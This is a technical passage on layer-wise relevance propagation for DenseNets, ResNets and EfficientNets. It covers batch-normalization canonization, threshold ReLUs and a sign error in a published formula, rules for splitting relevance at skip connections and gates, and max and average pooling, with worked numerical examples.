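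A user raised the problem in Zennit's public issue tracker in September 2022, under the title *How to add support to DenseNet from torchvision* (torchvision is PyTorch's collection of image models). Someone replying for the project explained that several batch normalization layers connect to several linear layers, and showed that DenseNet-121 gave poor heatmaps without canonization. They suggested the epsilon rule for batch normalization as a stopgap, but it gave only slightly better results on a photograph of a lighthouse.

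### Moving batch normalization past the ReLU

The first batch normalization in each dense layer has to be merged into the convolution after the ReLU. To do this, Pahde and colleagues replace the ReLU with a threshold ReLU and move the normalization after it.

Write the normalization of one channel as $\mathrm{BN}(x) = sx + t$, with $s$ not zero. Its output is zero at

$$\theta = -\frac{t}{s} = m - \frac{h}{s}$$

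where $m$ is the stored mean and $h$ the learned shift, as before. Pahde and colleagues call this threshold $z$, but here $z$ already stands for a weighted sum. The new activation $T$ must satisfy

$$s\,T(x) + t = \mathrm{ReLU}(sx + t)$$

If $sx + t$ is positive, the ReLU leaves it alone, so $T(x) = x$. Otherwise the right-hand side is zero, so $T(x)$ must be $\theta$. Since $sx + t = s(x - \theta)$, a positive scale makes the unit active above $\theta$, and a negative scale makes it active below $\theta$:

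$$T(x) = \begin{cases} \max(x, \theta) & \text{if } s > 0 \\ \min(x, \theta) & \text{if } s < 0 \end{cases}$$

The sequence BN, ReLU, convolution is now threshold ReLU, BN, convolution. The convolution can absorb the normalization in front of it, as in the previous section. The 3×3 convolutions pad their input, so they need the position-dependent bias described earlier. The 1×1 convolutions use no padding, so they need only one bias value per output channel.

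A channel whose scale is zero has no threshold. It outputs the constant $\mathrm{ReLU}(t)$ for every image, and this constant can be folded into the next layer's bias.

### A sign error in the published formula

For a negative scale, Pahde and colleagues' formula keeps $x$ when $x < -z$, but the condition derived above is $x < z$. Both the preprint and the published workshop version contain the minus sign.

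The channel $\mathrm{BN}(x) = -2x + 6$, with a threshold of 3, is enough to test the two conditions:

| Input $x$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{BN}(x))$ | Keep $x$ if $x < 3$ | Keep $x$ if $x < -3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | $T = 1$, then BN gives 4 | $T = 3$, then BN gives 0 |
| 5 | 0 | $T = 3$, then BN gives 0 | $T = 3$, then BN gives 0 |

The printed condition fails at $x = 1$, where it switches off a unit that should be active. Both conditions work at $x = 5$, so a test at that point alone would miss the error. In general, the printed condition gives the wrong output for every input between $-\theta$ and $\theta$. If the threshold is negative, it keeps a unit active that should be off. For example, with $-2x - 6$ and $x = 1$, it outputs −8 where the original network outputs 0.

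*lrp_general6.py*, a script that implements LRP for ResNets and DenseNets, has the correct condition, so the error in the paper may be only in the printed formula. The script's threshold unit is called "clamplayer", though a comment suggests "threshrelu" would be a better name. Anyone implementing the canonization can check it by running the same images through the network before and after, since the outputs should agree up to rounding.

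### Units that are off can receive relevance

An ordinary ReLU that is off outputs zero and gets no relevance. A threshold ReLU outputs $\theta$ instead. The merged layer multiplies this by $sw$, where $w$ is the original weight, for a contribution of

$$s w \theta = -wt$$

When a unit is off, its contribution of $-wt$ cancels the $+wt$ that the same channel adds to the merged bias, so the output is correct. But LRP divides relevance according to the separate contributions, so the unit can now receive some of it.

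For example, suppose a neuron has two input channels, weights (1, 1) and no bias. The first channel has a value of 2, which its normalization leaves unchanged. The second has a value of 1, which its normalization, $x - 4$, changes to −3, so its ReLU outputs 0. The neuron's output of 2 comes entirely from the first channel.

After canonization, the second channel's threshold is 4, so the two units output 2 and 4. The merged weights are still (1, 1) and the bias is −4, which makes the contributions 2, 4 and −4. The relevance of 2 reaches the units as follows:

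| Layout and rule | First channel | Second channel | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, LRP-0 or positive-only | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Canonized, LRP-0, bias counted | 2 | 4 | −4 |
| Canonized, LRP-0, bias left out | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0 |
| Canonized, positive-only | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0 |

Under the positive-only rule, two thirds of the relevance goes to a channel that is off. Any other value below 4 in that channel would give the same output. Counting the bias doesn't change this, because the rule leaves out negative biases.

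The next step depends on the rule for the threshold ReLU. In this example, a pass-through rule would send the 1.33 units on to the convolutions that computed the second channel, and eventually to the pixels.

The alternative is to stop relevance at units that are off and treat their constant output $\theta$ as a bias. With LRP-0 and the bias counted, this gives the right answer, because the 4 and the −4 both stay with constants and cancel, leaving 2 for the first channel. The result also matches the gradient multiplied by the input. With the positive-only rule, however, only 0.67 of the original 2 units of relevance would continue toward the image.

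Pass-through is easier to defend when the shift $t$ is positive. The channel $-2x + 6$ is off at $x = 5$, and with a weight of 1 it contributes −6 in the merged layer. Setting $x$ to zero would turn the channel on and raise the neuron's sum by 6, so −6 correctly measures the effect of removing $x$. If the shift is negative, as in the table, an input of zero leaves the channel off, so there is no such effect.

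Measuring each unit's activation from $\theta$ rather than from zero would give the same relevances as leaving the normalization unmerged. Units that are off would contribute nothing, and an active unit would contribute $sw(x - \theta)$, which equals $w(sx + t)$, its contribution in the original layout.

### Negative inputs to the merged convolution

Unlike an ordinary ReLU, a threshold ReLU can output negative values, which the usual formula for the positive-only rule does not allow for.

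Suppose one channel has the value −0.5 and a normalization of $x + 1$. This value is above the channel's threshold of −1, so the threshold ReLU outputs it unchanged. A second channel outputs 1, and its normalization changes nothing. With weights of 1, the merged layer has contributions of −0.5 and 1 and a bias of 1, for an output of 1.5. The formula selects positive weights, so it keeps both channels. If the bias is left out of the denominator, the formula divides each contribution by their sum of 0.5 and multiplies by the output of 1.5. The first channel then receives a relevance of −1.5 and the second receives 3, although the rule is supposed to use only positive contributions.

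Software therefore needs to select contributions by the sign of the product $a_j w_{jk}$ rather than the sign of the weight. The first channel then gets nothing and the second gets 1.5. The gamma rule needs the same change because it also singles out positive weights.

### The proposed code for Zennit

Yolcu, a co-author of the paper by Pahde and colleagues, proposed adding an implementation to Zennit's code in the pull request *Densenet canonizations* (2022). The implementation finds each sequence of batch normalization, ReLU and linear layer, and attaches hooks to the ReLU. Hooks are functions that PyTorch runs when a layer computes its output or its gradient. The forward hook makes the ReLU behave like a threshold ReLU, and there is a matching backward hook. The description does not specify whether a unit that is off passes its relevance on, although this choice can affect most of the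 relevance, as in the example above. In *lrp_general6.py*, the threshold unit by default uses the same backward function as ordinary ReLUs, so if that function uses pass-through, relevance will continue through units that are off.

The longer dense layer allows two ways to canonize. Its second batch normalization directly follows the 1×1 convolution, which feeds nothing else, so this one can merge backward. The pull request offers both orders:

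| Order | First batch normalization | Second batch normalization |
|---|---|---|
| Merge backward where possible, then use the threshold ReLU | Forward, into the 1×1 convolution | Backward, into the 1×1 convolution |
| Use the threshold ReLU first | Forward, into the 1×1 convolution | Forward, into the 3×3 convolution |

Both networks compute the same function, but they can give different explanations. According to the pull request, both remove the artifacts from the heatmaps, and merging backward first "seems to be better quantitatively", but it gives no figures. One plausible reason is that merging backward keeps an ordinary ReLU before the 3×3 convolution, so the units there output zero when off and never output negative values. It also avoids the position-dependent bias that the 3×3 convolution would otherwise need.

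The beginning and end of a DenseNet need separate treatment. The first batch normalization layer comes right after a convolution, before any dense block, and merges back into that convolution as in a ResNet. An average pooling layer is between the last ReLU and the classifier. The last batch normalization can move past this pooling layer too, because averaging commutes with a fixed scale and shift. Torchvision applies the last ReLU and the pooling inside the model's forward function instead of defining them as layers, so the pull request first turns them into layers that the canonizer can find.

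The pull request also makes two smaller fixes to how canonizers change a model and restore it. After a merge, Zennit leaves the batch normalization layer in place and sets its parameters so that it should do nothing. But the layer still divides by $\sqrt{1 + \delta}$, which shrinks every value by about five parts in a million if $\delta$ is 0.00001. The pull request therefore sets $\delta$ to zero. It also undoes canonizers in reverse order, because if two of them had changed the same layer, undoing them in another order might not restore the original weights.

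A reviewer asked for changes, including replacing the hooks with a modified forward function. The canonizers in Zennit's documentation merge batch normalization only into a linear layer before it, which is not enough for a DenseNet.

### Relevance through concatenation

Concatenation needs no LRP rule of its own. It copies each value to one place in a longer list, so each output depends on a single input. In the backward pass, LRP splits the list of relevances at the same channel boundaries and returns each piece to the layer that produced those channels.

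When several layers use the same feature, LRP adds up the relevance that each layer passes back to it. This is the sum over $k$ in the basic formula, applied to neurons in different layers. *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (2024), which uses LRP during training to make classifiers ignore the background, applies the same sum where a ResNet block's input splits into two paths.

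For example, a small block has an input $x_0$ and two layers that produce $x_1$ and $x_2$, with one channel each. The next part of the network takes all three as input and passes back relevances of 1, 2 and 3.

1. The second layer computed $x_2$ from $x_0$ and $x_1$. Suppose its rules divide the 3 units into 1 for $x_0$ and 2 for $x_1$.
2. Now $x_1$ has 2 units from the end of the block and 2 from the second layer, or 4 in total. The first layer passes all 4 to $x_0$.
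3. The input $x_0$ has 1 unit from the end of the block, 1 from the second layer and 4 from the first, which makes 6.

The block received 6 units of relevance and returned 6. The order matters because $x_1$ must receive relevance from everything that uses it before the first layer passes any down.

In a canonized DenseNet, each layer that takes a feature as input applies its own threshold ReLU to it, so the feature can be on for one layer and off for another. For example, the feature of value 2 from earlier is on for the layer that computes $2x - 1$ and off for the one that computes $-x + 1$. If threshold units use pass-through, the feature may receive relevance from both layers, even though a small change in it affects only one of them.

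### Merging across a concatenation in the Relation Network

Concatenation also restricts which weights a merge may change. In the Relation Network, the convolutional image encoder applies batch normalization after the ReLU. The ReLU prevents merging the normalization into the preceding convolution, but the normalization can be merged directly into the next convolution, without a threshold ReLU.

The last normalization in the image encoder has no convolution after it, so it merges into the fully connected layer described earlier, where only the weights applied to the 48 image features change. In the implementation that Pahde and colleagues canonize, those features are at positions 0–23 and 26–49 of the input, counting from zero. Both sets come from the same 24 normalized channels, so each channel's scale and shift apply at two positions.

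Merging the normalization into a layer must leave the weights on unnormalized inputs unchanged. Suppose a layer takes an image feature of 2, which the normalization $3x - 1$ turns into 5, and a question value of 4, which is not normalized. With weights of 1 and 0.5 and no bias, the output is $5 + 2 = 7$. The merged layer has weights of 3 and 0.5 and a bias of −1, so its output is also $6 + 2 - 1 = 7$. Scaling both weights by 3 would give $6 + 6 - 1 = 11$.

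Under LRP-0 with the bias included, the image feature gets 6 of the 7 units, the question value gets 2 and the bias gets −1. Passing relevance through the normalization unchanged would give 5 to the image feature and 2 to the question value, so the merge changes only the image feature's share. If the bias is left out, the two inputs divide the 7 units in the ratio 6 to 2. The question value then gets 1.75 instead of 2, so normalizing the image features also changes the question's relevance.

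## Splitting relevance where a skip connection is added back

A ResNet block adds its skip connection to its residual branch instead of concatenating features as a DenseNet does. Each output value is the sum of one value from each path, so LRP needs a rule for dividing its relevance between the two.

ResNet-50 has sixteen residual blocks. In each block, the residual branch applies a 1×1 convolution that reduces the number of channels, then a 3×3 convolution, then another 1×1 convolution that restores or increases the number of channels. The block adds the result to the skip connection's value and applies a ReLU. In twelve blocks, the skip connection is an identity that leaves the input unchanged. In the other four, the input and output shapes differ, so the skip connection applies a 1×1 convolution, called a projection.

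### One block in reverse

The backward pass through a block has four steps, which *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* sets out for all the standard ResNets:

1. Relevance passes through the final ReLU unchanged.
2. At the addition, each value's relevance splits into a share for the skip connection and a share for the branch.
3. The branch's share travels down through its convolutions under the usual rules. The other share goes straight to the block's input, or through the projection if there is one.
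4. Where the paths forked, the two results add up to the relevance of the block's input.

For example, suppose a block has two inputs, $x_1 = 5$ and $x_2 = 2$. The skip connection carries $x_1$, and the branch computes $-2x_2 = -4$, so the sum is 1. Addition is a linear layer with both weights equal to 1, so LRP-0 divides one unit of relevance into 5 for the skip connection and −4 for the branch. Then $x_1$ receives 5 and $x_2$ receives −4, which sum to 1.

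If the branch had computed $-0.8x_1$ instead, its output would still be −4, but both shares would return to $x_1$, giving it a relevance of $5 - 4 = 1$. Any other split that conserves relevance would also give $x_1$ a relevance of 1. The choice of splitting rule therefore matters only when the two paths depend on different inputs.

### Why copying relevance doubles the total

A small increase in either input of an addition raises the sum by the same amount, so gradient code copies the incoming gradient to both inputs. If LRP software reuses that code without a rule for additions, it copies the relevance as well. Each addition then doubles the total relevance, and sixteen residual blocks multiply it by $2^{16}$, or 65,536.

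This error is not visible in the heatmap. In all the rules described so far, doubling the relevance that enters a layer doubles every share that leaves it, so copying gives the same result as an equal split multiplied by two. Every route through a ResNet crosses all sixteen additions, so every pixel's relevance grows by the same factor. This doesn't change the ranking of the pixels or the score of a test that uses only the ranking. The zero-bias check described earlier would reveal the error.

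Copying is correct if the backward pass carries relevance divided by activation, the factor $c$ in $R = ac$. In the example, the sum has activation 1 and relevance 1, so $c = 1$. Each path receives a copy of $c$, and multiplying it by the path's value gives relevances of 5 and −4, as LRP-0 requires.

LRP-Flex, an implementation of the epsilon rule in *Faster ISNet*, works this way. It uses PyTorch's usual gradient computation but multiplies the value passing back through each ReLU by $a/(a+\varepsilon)$, where $a$ is the ReLU's output, then multiplies the final result by the input image. Additions need no special code. The method requires every activation function in the hidden layers to be a ReLU, but its code is about a tenth as long as the project's layer-by-layer implementation, which has about 4,000 lines.

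### Five splits of the same addition

Write $p$ for the value from the skip connection and $q$ for the value from the branch. The signed proportional split is LRP-0 applied to the addition:

$$R_p = \frac{p}{p+q}R, \qquad R_q = \frac{q}{p+q}R$$

Otsuki, Iida and colleagues (2024), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet*, propose using absolute values:

$$R_p = \frac{|p|}{|p|+|q|}R, \qquad R_q = \frac{|q|}{|p|+|q|}R$$

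They also test an equal split and a variant that sends everything down the branch when the skip connection is an identity. A positive-only split replaces negative values of $p$ and $q$ with zero before dividing. With $p = 5$, $q = -4$ and one unit of relevance, the rules give:

| Split | Skip connection | Branch |
|---|---|---|
| Signed proportional | 5 | −4 |
| Equal | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Absolute-value ratio | 0.56 | 0.44 |
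| Positive-only | 1 | 0 |
| Everything to the branch | 0 | 1 |

All five rules conserve relevance, so conservation can't be used to choose between them. Removing the branch would raise the sum from 1 to 5, yet three of the rules give the branch a positive share of the relevance, and only the signed split gives it a negative share.

The signed shares match how removing each path would affect the sum, but not always how it would affect the block's output, because a ReLU follows the sum. Removing the skip connection would lower the sum by 5, to −4, but would lower the output only from 1 to 0. Measured by the output, the positive-only split gives the skip connection the right share, though it leaves out the branch's negative effect.

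The positive-only split can always assign relevance to at least one of the two values. When the final ReLU is active, their sum is positive, so at least one of them must be positive.

*Faster ISNet* uses both the signed and the positive-only split, each with a small $\varepsilon$ in the denominator. One of its training methods, Dual ISNet, computes a heatmap with each rule and penalizes background relevance in both. The positive-only heatmap shows background features that raise a class score, and the signed heatmap is needed to show those that lower it.

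### When the two paths nearly cancel

Like LRP-0, the signed split produces large shares when contributions nearly cancel. With $p = 5$ and $q = -4.9$, the sum is 0.1, so one unit of relevance is split into 50 and −49. The equal, absolute-value and positive-only splits never produce a share larger than the relevance they divide.

In practice, a unit with a small activation tends to have little relevance, because the LRP rules multiply each share by the activation. If the sum of 0.1 has a relevance of 0.1, the signed shares are 5 and −4.9. They still add up to 0.1, but the total of their absolute values is 9.9. If this happens in many blocks, the heatmap can fill with large positive and negative values that almost cancel. An $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 shrinks the shares only slightly, to 4.55 and −4.45.

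Reports differ on how serious this is. Nyiri and Gibaru (2025), in *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, found that the epsilon rule caused numerical overflow on ResNet-50 unless $\varepsilon$ was above 1, and values that large gave poor heatmaps. But *Faster ISNet* trained ResNet-50 classifiers using heatmaps from the epsilon rule with an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01.

The overflow may come from how Nyiri and Gibaru's formula handles the bias and $\varepsilon$ rather than from the signed split. Their formula leaves the bias out of the denominator. If a neuron's inputs contribute 0.01 and its bias is 2, its activation is 2.01, and dividing by 0.01 multiplies the relevance by 201 for every unit of $c$. With the bias included, the corresponding ratio is $a/(a+\varepsilon)$, which never exceeds 1. Their formula also adds $\varepsilon$ without matching the sign of the denominator, which can move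 a negative sum closer to zero.

The training experiments give indirect evidence that the signed split is usable. Photographs of 120 dog breeds had a number in the background identifying the breed, and the researchers tested each classifier with the number present, absent or misleading. Scores are areas under the ROC curve, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 1 with the number present, 0.547 without it and 0.454 with a misleading one. Selective ISNet, a network trained with one epsilon-rule heatmap per image, scored about 0.80 in all three cases. It scored 0.90 when the training also penalized background relevance in intermediate layers. A version that used the gradient multiplied by the input (LRP-0) scored only 0.55, because its training did not converge properly.

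If the epsilon-rule heatmaps had not shown the network's use of the number, penalizing background relevance would not have stopped the network from using it. The poor result for LRP-0 suggests that even a small $\varepsilon$ can help a great deal in a deep network. But $\varepsilon$ acts in every layer, so the experiment does not isolate how much of the benefit comes from using it at the additions.

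### Merging the addition into the last convolution

No activation function separates the branch's last convolution from the addition, so once batch normalization has been merged into that convolution, the convolution and the addition can become one linear layer. Its inputs are the branch's last hidden activations and the skip connection's value, the second with a weight of 1. Combining them is also canonization, and it removes the need for a separate splitting rule.

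Suppose the branch's output of −4 comes from two hidden activations that contribute 6 and −10, and there is no bias. The merged layer has contributions of 5, 6 and −10. One unit of relevance then divides as follows:

| Layout and rule | Skip connection | First hidden activation | Second hidden activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate, LRP-0 | 5 | 6 | −10 |
| Merged, LRP-0 | 5 | 6 | −10 |
| Separate, positive-only throughout | 1 | 0 | 0 |
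| Merged, positive-only | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Separate, absolute-value ratio, then positive-only | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0 |
| Separate, equal split, then positive-only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

LRP-0 again gives the same result in both layouts, but the positive-only rule does not. With a separate addition, the branch counts as a single negative contribution and gets no relevance, although one of its hidden activations raised the sum by 6. In the merged layer, that activation receives more than half the relevance.

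The absolute-value ratio comes close to the merged result here. It gives relevance to a branch that lowered the sum, but the positive-only rule then passes this relevance to the hidden activation that raised the sum. Otsuki and colleagues use both rules together, so the ratio rule may be more sensible in their setup than it looks at the addition alone. However, the two results do not always agree. If the hidden activations contributed 10 and −10, the branch's output would be zero and the ratio rule would give the branch nothing, while the merged layer would give the first activation two thirds of the relevance.

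### Testing the ratio rule on ResNet-50

Otsuki and colleagues tested their method on ImageNet and on CUB, a dataset of photographs of 200 bird species. They sampled 1,000 images from each dataset, spread evenly over the classes, and set pixels in them to zero. They used the positive-only rule for the convolutions, the pooling layers and the final fully connected layer, and passed relevance through batch normalization unchanged.

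They also added heat quantization because the raw heatmaps concentrated too much relevance in irrelevant regions. It divides the range between the lowest and highest relevance into eight equal steps and rounds each pixel's relevance down to the nearest one.

The table gives insertion-deletion scores as percentages. Integrated Gradients is the method from the first section. Guided backpropagation is a gradient method that discards negative values at each ReLU. Grad-CAM and Score-CAM produce coarse heatmaps by weighting and adding feature maps from a late convolutional layer.

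| Method | CUB | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| LRP baseline | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.6 | −1.1 |
| Guided backpropagation | 2.8 | 5.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 45.3 | 37.1 |
| Score-CAM | 45.7 | 35.5 |
| Ratio splitting with quantization | 58.2 | 54.5 |

On CUB, almost all of ratio splitting's advantage over the other pixel-level methods comes from insertion. It scored 59.5 on insertion, compared with 4.2 for guided backpropagation and 2.0 for Integrated Gradients. The deletion scores, where lower is better, were 1.4, 1.4 and 1.5 in the same order. Inserting scattered pixels into a black image does little to restore a class score, so heatmaps with large connected regions probably score better on insertion. On ImageNet, ratio splitting was also clearly better on deletion, at 1.8 compared with 5.7 for guided backpropagation.

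A second experiment on ImageNet compared the splitting rules directly:

| Split | Identity skip connections receive relevance | Insertion | Deletion | Insertion-deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | No | 54.3 | 3.3 | 51.0 |
| Equal | Yes | 55.3 | 3.6 | 51.7 |
| Absolute-value ratio | No | 54.3 | 3.3 | 51.0 |
| Absolute-value ratio | Yes | 56.3 | 1.8 | 54.5 |

The ratio rule beat the equal split by 2.8 points when all skip connections received relevance, but the two rules scored the same when only the four projections did. These figures come from a single run on 1,000 images, and Otsuki and colleagues give no margin of error, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

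Quantization had a larger effect than any of these choices, raising the score from 37.6 to 51.0 in a separate test. The scores with quantization in that test match the rows where identity skip connections receive no relevance, so its effect on the final method is unknown.

This gain is odd because rounding can create ties between pixels but never reverses their order. If the test ranks pixels by the rounded values, as the paper describes, the whole 13.4-point improvement must come from the order in which tied pixels are inserted or deleted. For example, sorting software that leaves tied pixels in their original order would insert them row by row, forming connected strips. The paper presents quantization as part of the new method and reports no quantized versions of the competing heatmaps, which might also have gained from it.

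The choice of rules for the convolutions also mattered more than how relevance was split. The ratio method's score rose from 54.5 to 64.4 with the epsilon rule after the eighth block and the positive-only rule elsewhere. That gain is more than three times the gap between the ratio rule and the equal split, though Otsuki and colleagues call it slight.

The comparison with ordinary LRP is harder to interpret. The baseline used the epsilon rule, but it still scored 1.1 with the same mixture of rules. Quantization cannot explain most of the gap, because a variant without it scored 37.6. That variant also sent no relevance through the twelve identity skip connections. If a method can match Grad-CAM while ignoring most of the skip connections, a score of 1.1 suggests a specific fault in the baseline.

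Otsuki and colleagues do not specify how the baseline divides relevance at additions. A signed split could have filled its heatmaps with large values that nearly cancel. If the baseline also passed relevance through batch normalization, that could have reversed signs, as in the earlier examples. A ResNet with merged batch normalization would help separate these explanations, but their tables don't include one. The results somewhat support the ratio rule over an equal split in this setup, but they do not show that it beats a signed or positive-only split on a canonized network. A later section covers scores for ResNets before and after canonization.

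The method still scored no higher than Grad-CAM's average on 311 of the 1,000 ImageNet images. Among the 100 worst cases, the highlighted area was too small in 40 and too large in 25, and in 35 it covered pixels that did not directly contribute to the classification.

### Equalizing the totals of the two paths

Nyiri and Gibaru handle the addition differently because their method, Relative LRP, does not conserve relevance within each layer. It multiplies activation, weight and incoming relevance, then divides by the number of inputs instead of the sum of their contributions. This avoids dividing by small numbers, but each convolution changes the total relevance. The residual branch has several convolutions and an identity skip connection has none, so the two paths can return relevances of very different sizes. Adding them directly produced visible artifacts.

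They therefore rescale each path so that its total is the same at the start of the block as at the end. If $A_i$ and $B_i$ are the relevances that the skip connection and the branch return to input $i$, and $A^{\text{end}}$ and $B^{\text{end}}$ are the totals with which the two paths began their backward passes, the input's relevance is

$$R_i = A_i\,\frac{A^{\text{end}}}{\sum_j A_j} + B_i\,\frac{B^{\text{end}}}{\sum_j B_j}$$

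For example, if both paths begin with 1 unit of relevance, and the skip path returns a total of 1 while the branch returns 0.001, the rule multiplies the branch's relevances by 1,000 before adding the two paths together. The formula does not define how relevance is split between the paths at the addition. Nyiri and Gibaru describe an identity skip connection as having the same contributions at its input as at its output. If this means that both paths receive a full copy of the relevance, the method splits it equally but doubles the total.

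The rescaling brings back the division by small values that Relative LRP was meant to avoid. If a branch returns relevances of 3 and −2.99, their total is only 0.01. To restore a total of 1, the rule divides both by 0.01, giving 300 and −299. Nyiri and Gibaru acknowledge that ResNet skip connections are the one exception to their claim of avoiding such divisions.

The evaluation of Relative LRP used 2,000 synthetic images from the ImageNet categories, keeping the top-ranked pixels and blacking out the rest. ResNet-50 classified more of these images correctly with Relative LRP's pixels than with those from two versions of a rule that weights positive and negative contributions separately. The methods also used different convolution rules, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the rescaling. The evidence for the rescaling is a visual comparison of heatmaps with and without it.

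Some researchers still split relevance equally. Razzaq and Zhao (2025), in *A Novel Multimodal RUL Framework for Remaining Useful Life Estimation*, apply LRP to a network that predicts how long a machine's bearings will last. At each addition, they divide the relevance by the number of inputs, usually two. They call this LRP-0, but LRP-0 would divide the relevance in proportion to the signed values, giving 5 and −4 in the earlier example rather than two equal halves.

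Their description mentions storing the skip connection's activations to attribute its relevance, but the equal split doesn't use them. In the printed pseudocode, the step for an addition also recombines the two shares and adds the stored forward-pass output. That output is an activation, so adding it would break the conservation of relevance. The error may be only in the pseudocode, but anyone reusing it should check that the relevance totals match.

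### Grid patterns from strided shortcuts

Three of ResNet-50's four projections also halve the width and height of the feature map. Their 1×1 convolutions have a stride of 2, so they use only every second row and column. Three quarters of the positions never enter the skip connection and so cannot receive relevance from it.

The effect on the heatmap depends on which convolution in the residual branch downsamples the feature map. In the original ResNet-50, the branch's first 1×1 convolution has the stride, so the branch and the skip connection omit the same positions. The block does not use those positions, so no splitting rule can give them relevance. Torchvision's version moves the stride to the 3×3 convolution, whose overlapping windows cover the whole map.

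A completely uniform map still gives an uneven result in the second design. Suppose all activations and all weights in the 3×3 kernel are equal and positive, and every position after the addition carries one unit of relevance. To keep the example simple, treat the branch as this one convolution. Away from the edges, each 2×2 group of input positions receives:

| Position in the group | Skip connection alone | Branch alone | Equal split |
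|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 1 | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| Top right | 0 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 0.44 | 0.22 |

The shortcut uses only the top left position, which ends up with more than half the relevance. Sending all the relevance through the branch would not remove the pattern either, because four overlapping windows cover the bottom right position and only one covers the top left.

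The pattern becomes sparser with each strided shortcut. For a 224×224 image, the first blocks work on a 56×56 map and the last blocks on a 7×7 one. Relevance that follows only skip connections from the last blocks to the first reaches 49 of the 3,136 positions. The layers closer to the image then spread it out, but a regular grid can remain visible.

Nyiri and Gibaru attribute similar artifacts in another group's ResNet heatmaps mostly to the skip connection, where the backward pass expands a small map into a larger one. Their rescaling keeps one path from overwhelming the other, but it does not move relevance between positions within a path. In the uniform example, an equal split already gives the two paths equal totals, yet the grid remains.

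Otsuki and colleagues also found grid patterns with the ratio rule, while the equal split gave more diffuse heatmaps. They left the cause for future work. The strided shortcuts cannot fully explain the grid patterns, because relevance goes through them under both rules. Perhaps the ratio rule sends more relevance through the projections, where $|p|$ may be larger than $|q|$.

A grid in the heatmap can be accurate, because the block's output depends more on some positions than others. The gradient can have the same pattern. But people looking at a heatmap usually want to know which parts of the object mattered, and the grid comes from the network's strides rather than from the object. Averaging the relevance over small neighbourhoods would hide the grid but lose some detail.

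### Gates that multiply features

EfficientNet also has skip connections with additions, and its blocks contain another operation that the linear rules do not cover. A squeeze-and-excitation block averages each channel over the whole feature map and feeds the averages through two small layers to compute a gate, a number between 0 and 1, for each channel. It then multiplies every value in the channel by its gate, which weakens some channels more than others.

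Pahde and colleagues merge EfficientNet's batch normalization, but the gates remain because they change with the image and so cannot be merged into a convolution.

Suppose a feature of 4 meets a gate of 0.25, so that the output is 1, with one unit of relevance. Three possible treatments give:

| Treatment | Feature | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| Everything to the feature | 1 | 0 |
| Equal split | 0.5 | 0.5 |
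| Gradient multiplied by input | 1 | 1 |

Multiplying the gradient by the input doubles the total here. The slope with respect to the feature is the gate's value, 0.25, and the slope with respect to the gate is the feature's value, 4. Multiplying each slope by its input gives 1 both times, so the two contributions sum to 2, while the product of gate and feature is 1.

LRP implementations for recurrent networks, which also use gates, commonly assign all the relevance to the feature and none to the gate. The same rule works here if the programmer detaches the gate, so that the backward pass treats it as a constant, as with the divisor in layer normalization.

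As with that divisor, the explanation then leaves out any influence that acts through the gate. Suppose water in the background raises the gate of a "duck's bill" channel from 0.25 to 0.75, so that a feature value of 4 produces an output of 3 instead of 1. The rule assigns all 3 units of relevance to the bill and none to the water, although the water accounts for 2 of them.

An equal split would give the gate 1.5 units, some of which could reach the water. The gate depends on averages over the whole map, so its relevance can spread to every position, including ones that have little to do with the prediction. This effect grows with depth. In a chain of ten gated blocks without skip connections, only 1/1,024 of the relevance would reach the input without passing through a gate. Giving all the relevance to the feature keeps the heatmap much more localized, but it can miss a background cue of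 the kind that *Faster ISNet* was designed to remove.

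## Relevance through max pooling and average pooling

At a pooling layer, LRP must divide the relevance of each pooled value among the values in its window. For average pooling, the division follows from the rules for linear layers. For max pooling, there are two competing rules and little evidence for choosing between them.

### Average pooling is a linear layer

An average pool over $N$ values multiplies each of them by $1/N$ and adds the results, with no bias. LRP-0 therefore gives value $j$ the share

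$$R_j = \frac{a_j/N}{\sum_i a_i/N}R_k = \frac{a_j}{\sum_i a_i}R_k$$

In average pooling, the equal weights cancel, so each input receives relevance in proportion to its activation. If the window (4, 3, 1, 0) has a relevance of 8, its values receive 4, 3, 1 and 0. The gamma and positive-only rules give the same result as long as no value is negative. *Faster ISNet* treats pooling layers as equivalent convolutions so that the code for convolutions also handles pooling.

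Gradient code gives a different result if it treats relevance as a gradient. The average's derivative with respect to each of the four values is 1/4, so each value, including the zero, would receive 2 units. This equal split conserves relevance, so the zero-bias check described earlier would not detect the error. Zennit avoids it with a separate rule for average pooling.

Negative values cause the same problem in average pooling as in other linear layers. The window (4, 3, 1, −2) sums to 6, so LRP-0 divides 8 units of relevance into 5.33, 4, 1.33 and −2.67, while the positive-only rule gives 4, 3, 1 and 0.

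An average pool's inputs are never negative when they come straight from a ReLU, but they can be negative in DenseNet's transition layers, where a 2×2 average pool follows a 1×1 convolution with no activation function in between. The convolution and the pool can merge into one 2×2 convolution with a stride of 2, whose weights are a quarter of the originals. As with the addition in a ResNet block, merging them can change the result under the positive-only rule but not under LRP-0 with biases counted.

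### Rules for max pooling

A max pool over the window (4, 3, 1, 0) outputs 4. Four rules divide a relevance of 8 as follows:

| Rule | Value 4 | Value 3 | Value 1 | Value 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner-take-all | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Proportional | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Equal | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Max-take-most | 5.57 | 2.05 | 0.28 | 0.10 |

Winner-take-all, the oldest rule for max pooling, sends all relevance to the most active neuron in the pool. According to *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017), the original LRP paper by Bach and colleagues used it. *What is Relevant in a Text Document?* (2016) applies it to a text classifier, and *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) also uses it. Otsuki and colleagues' approach seems equivalent. They write max pooling as a matrix and apply the positive-only rule, and for any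 given image each row of that matrix has a single 1, at the position of the most active neuron.

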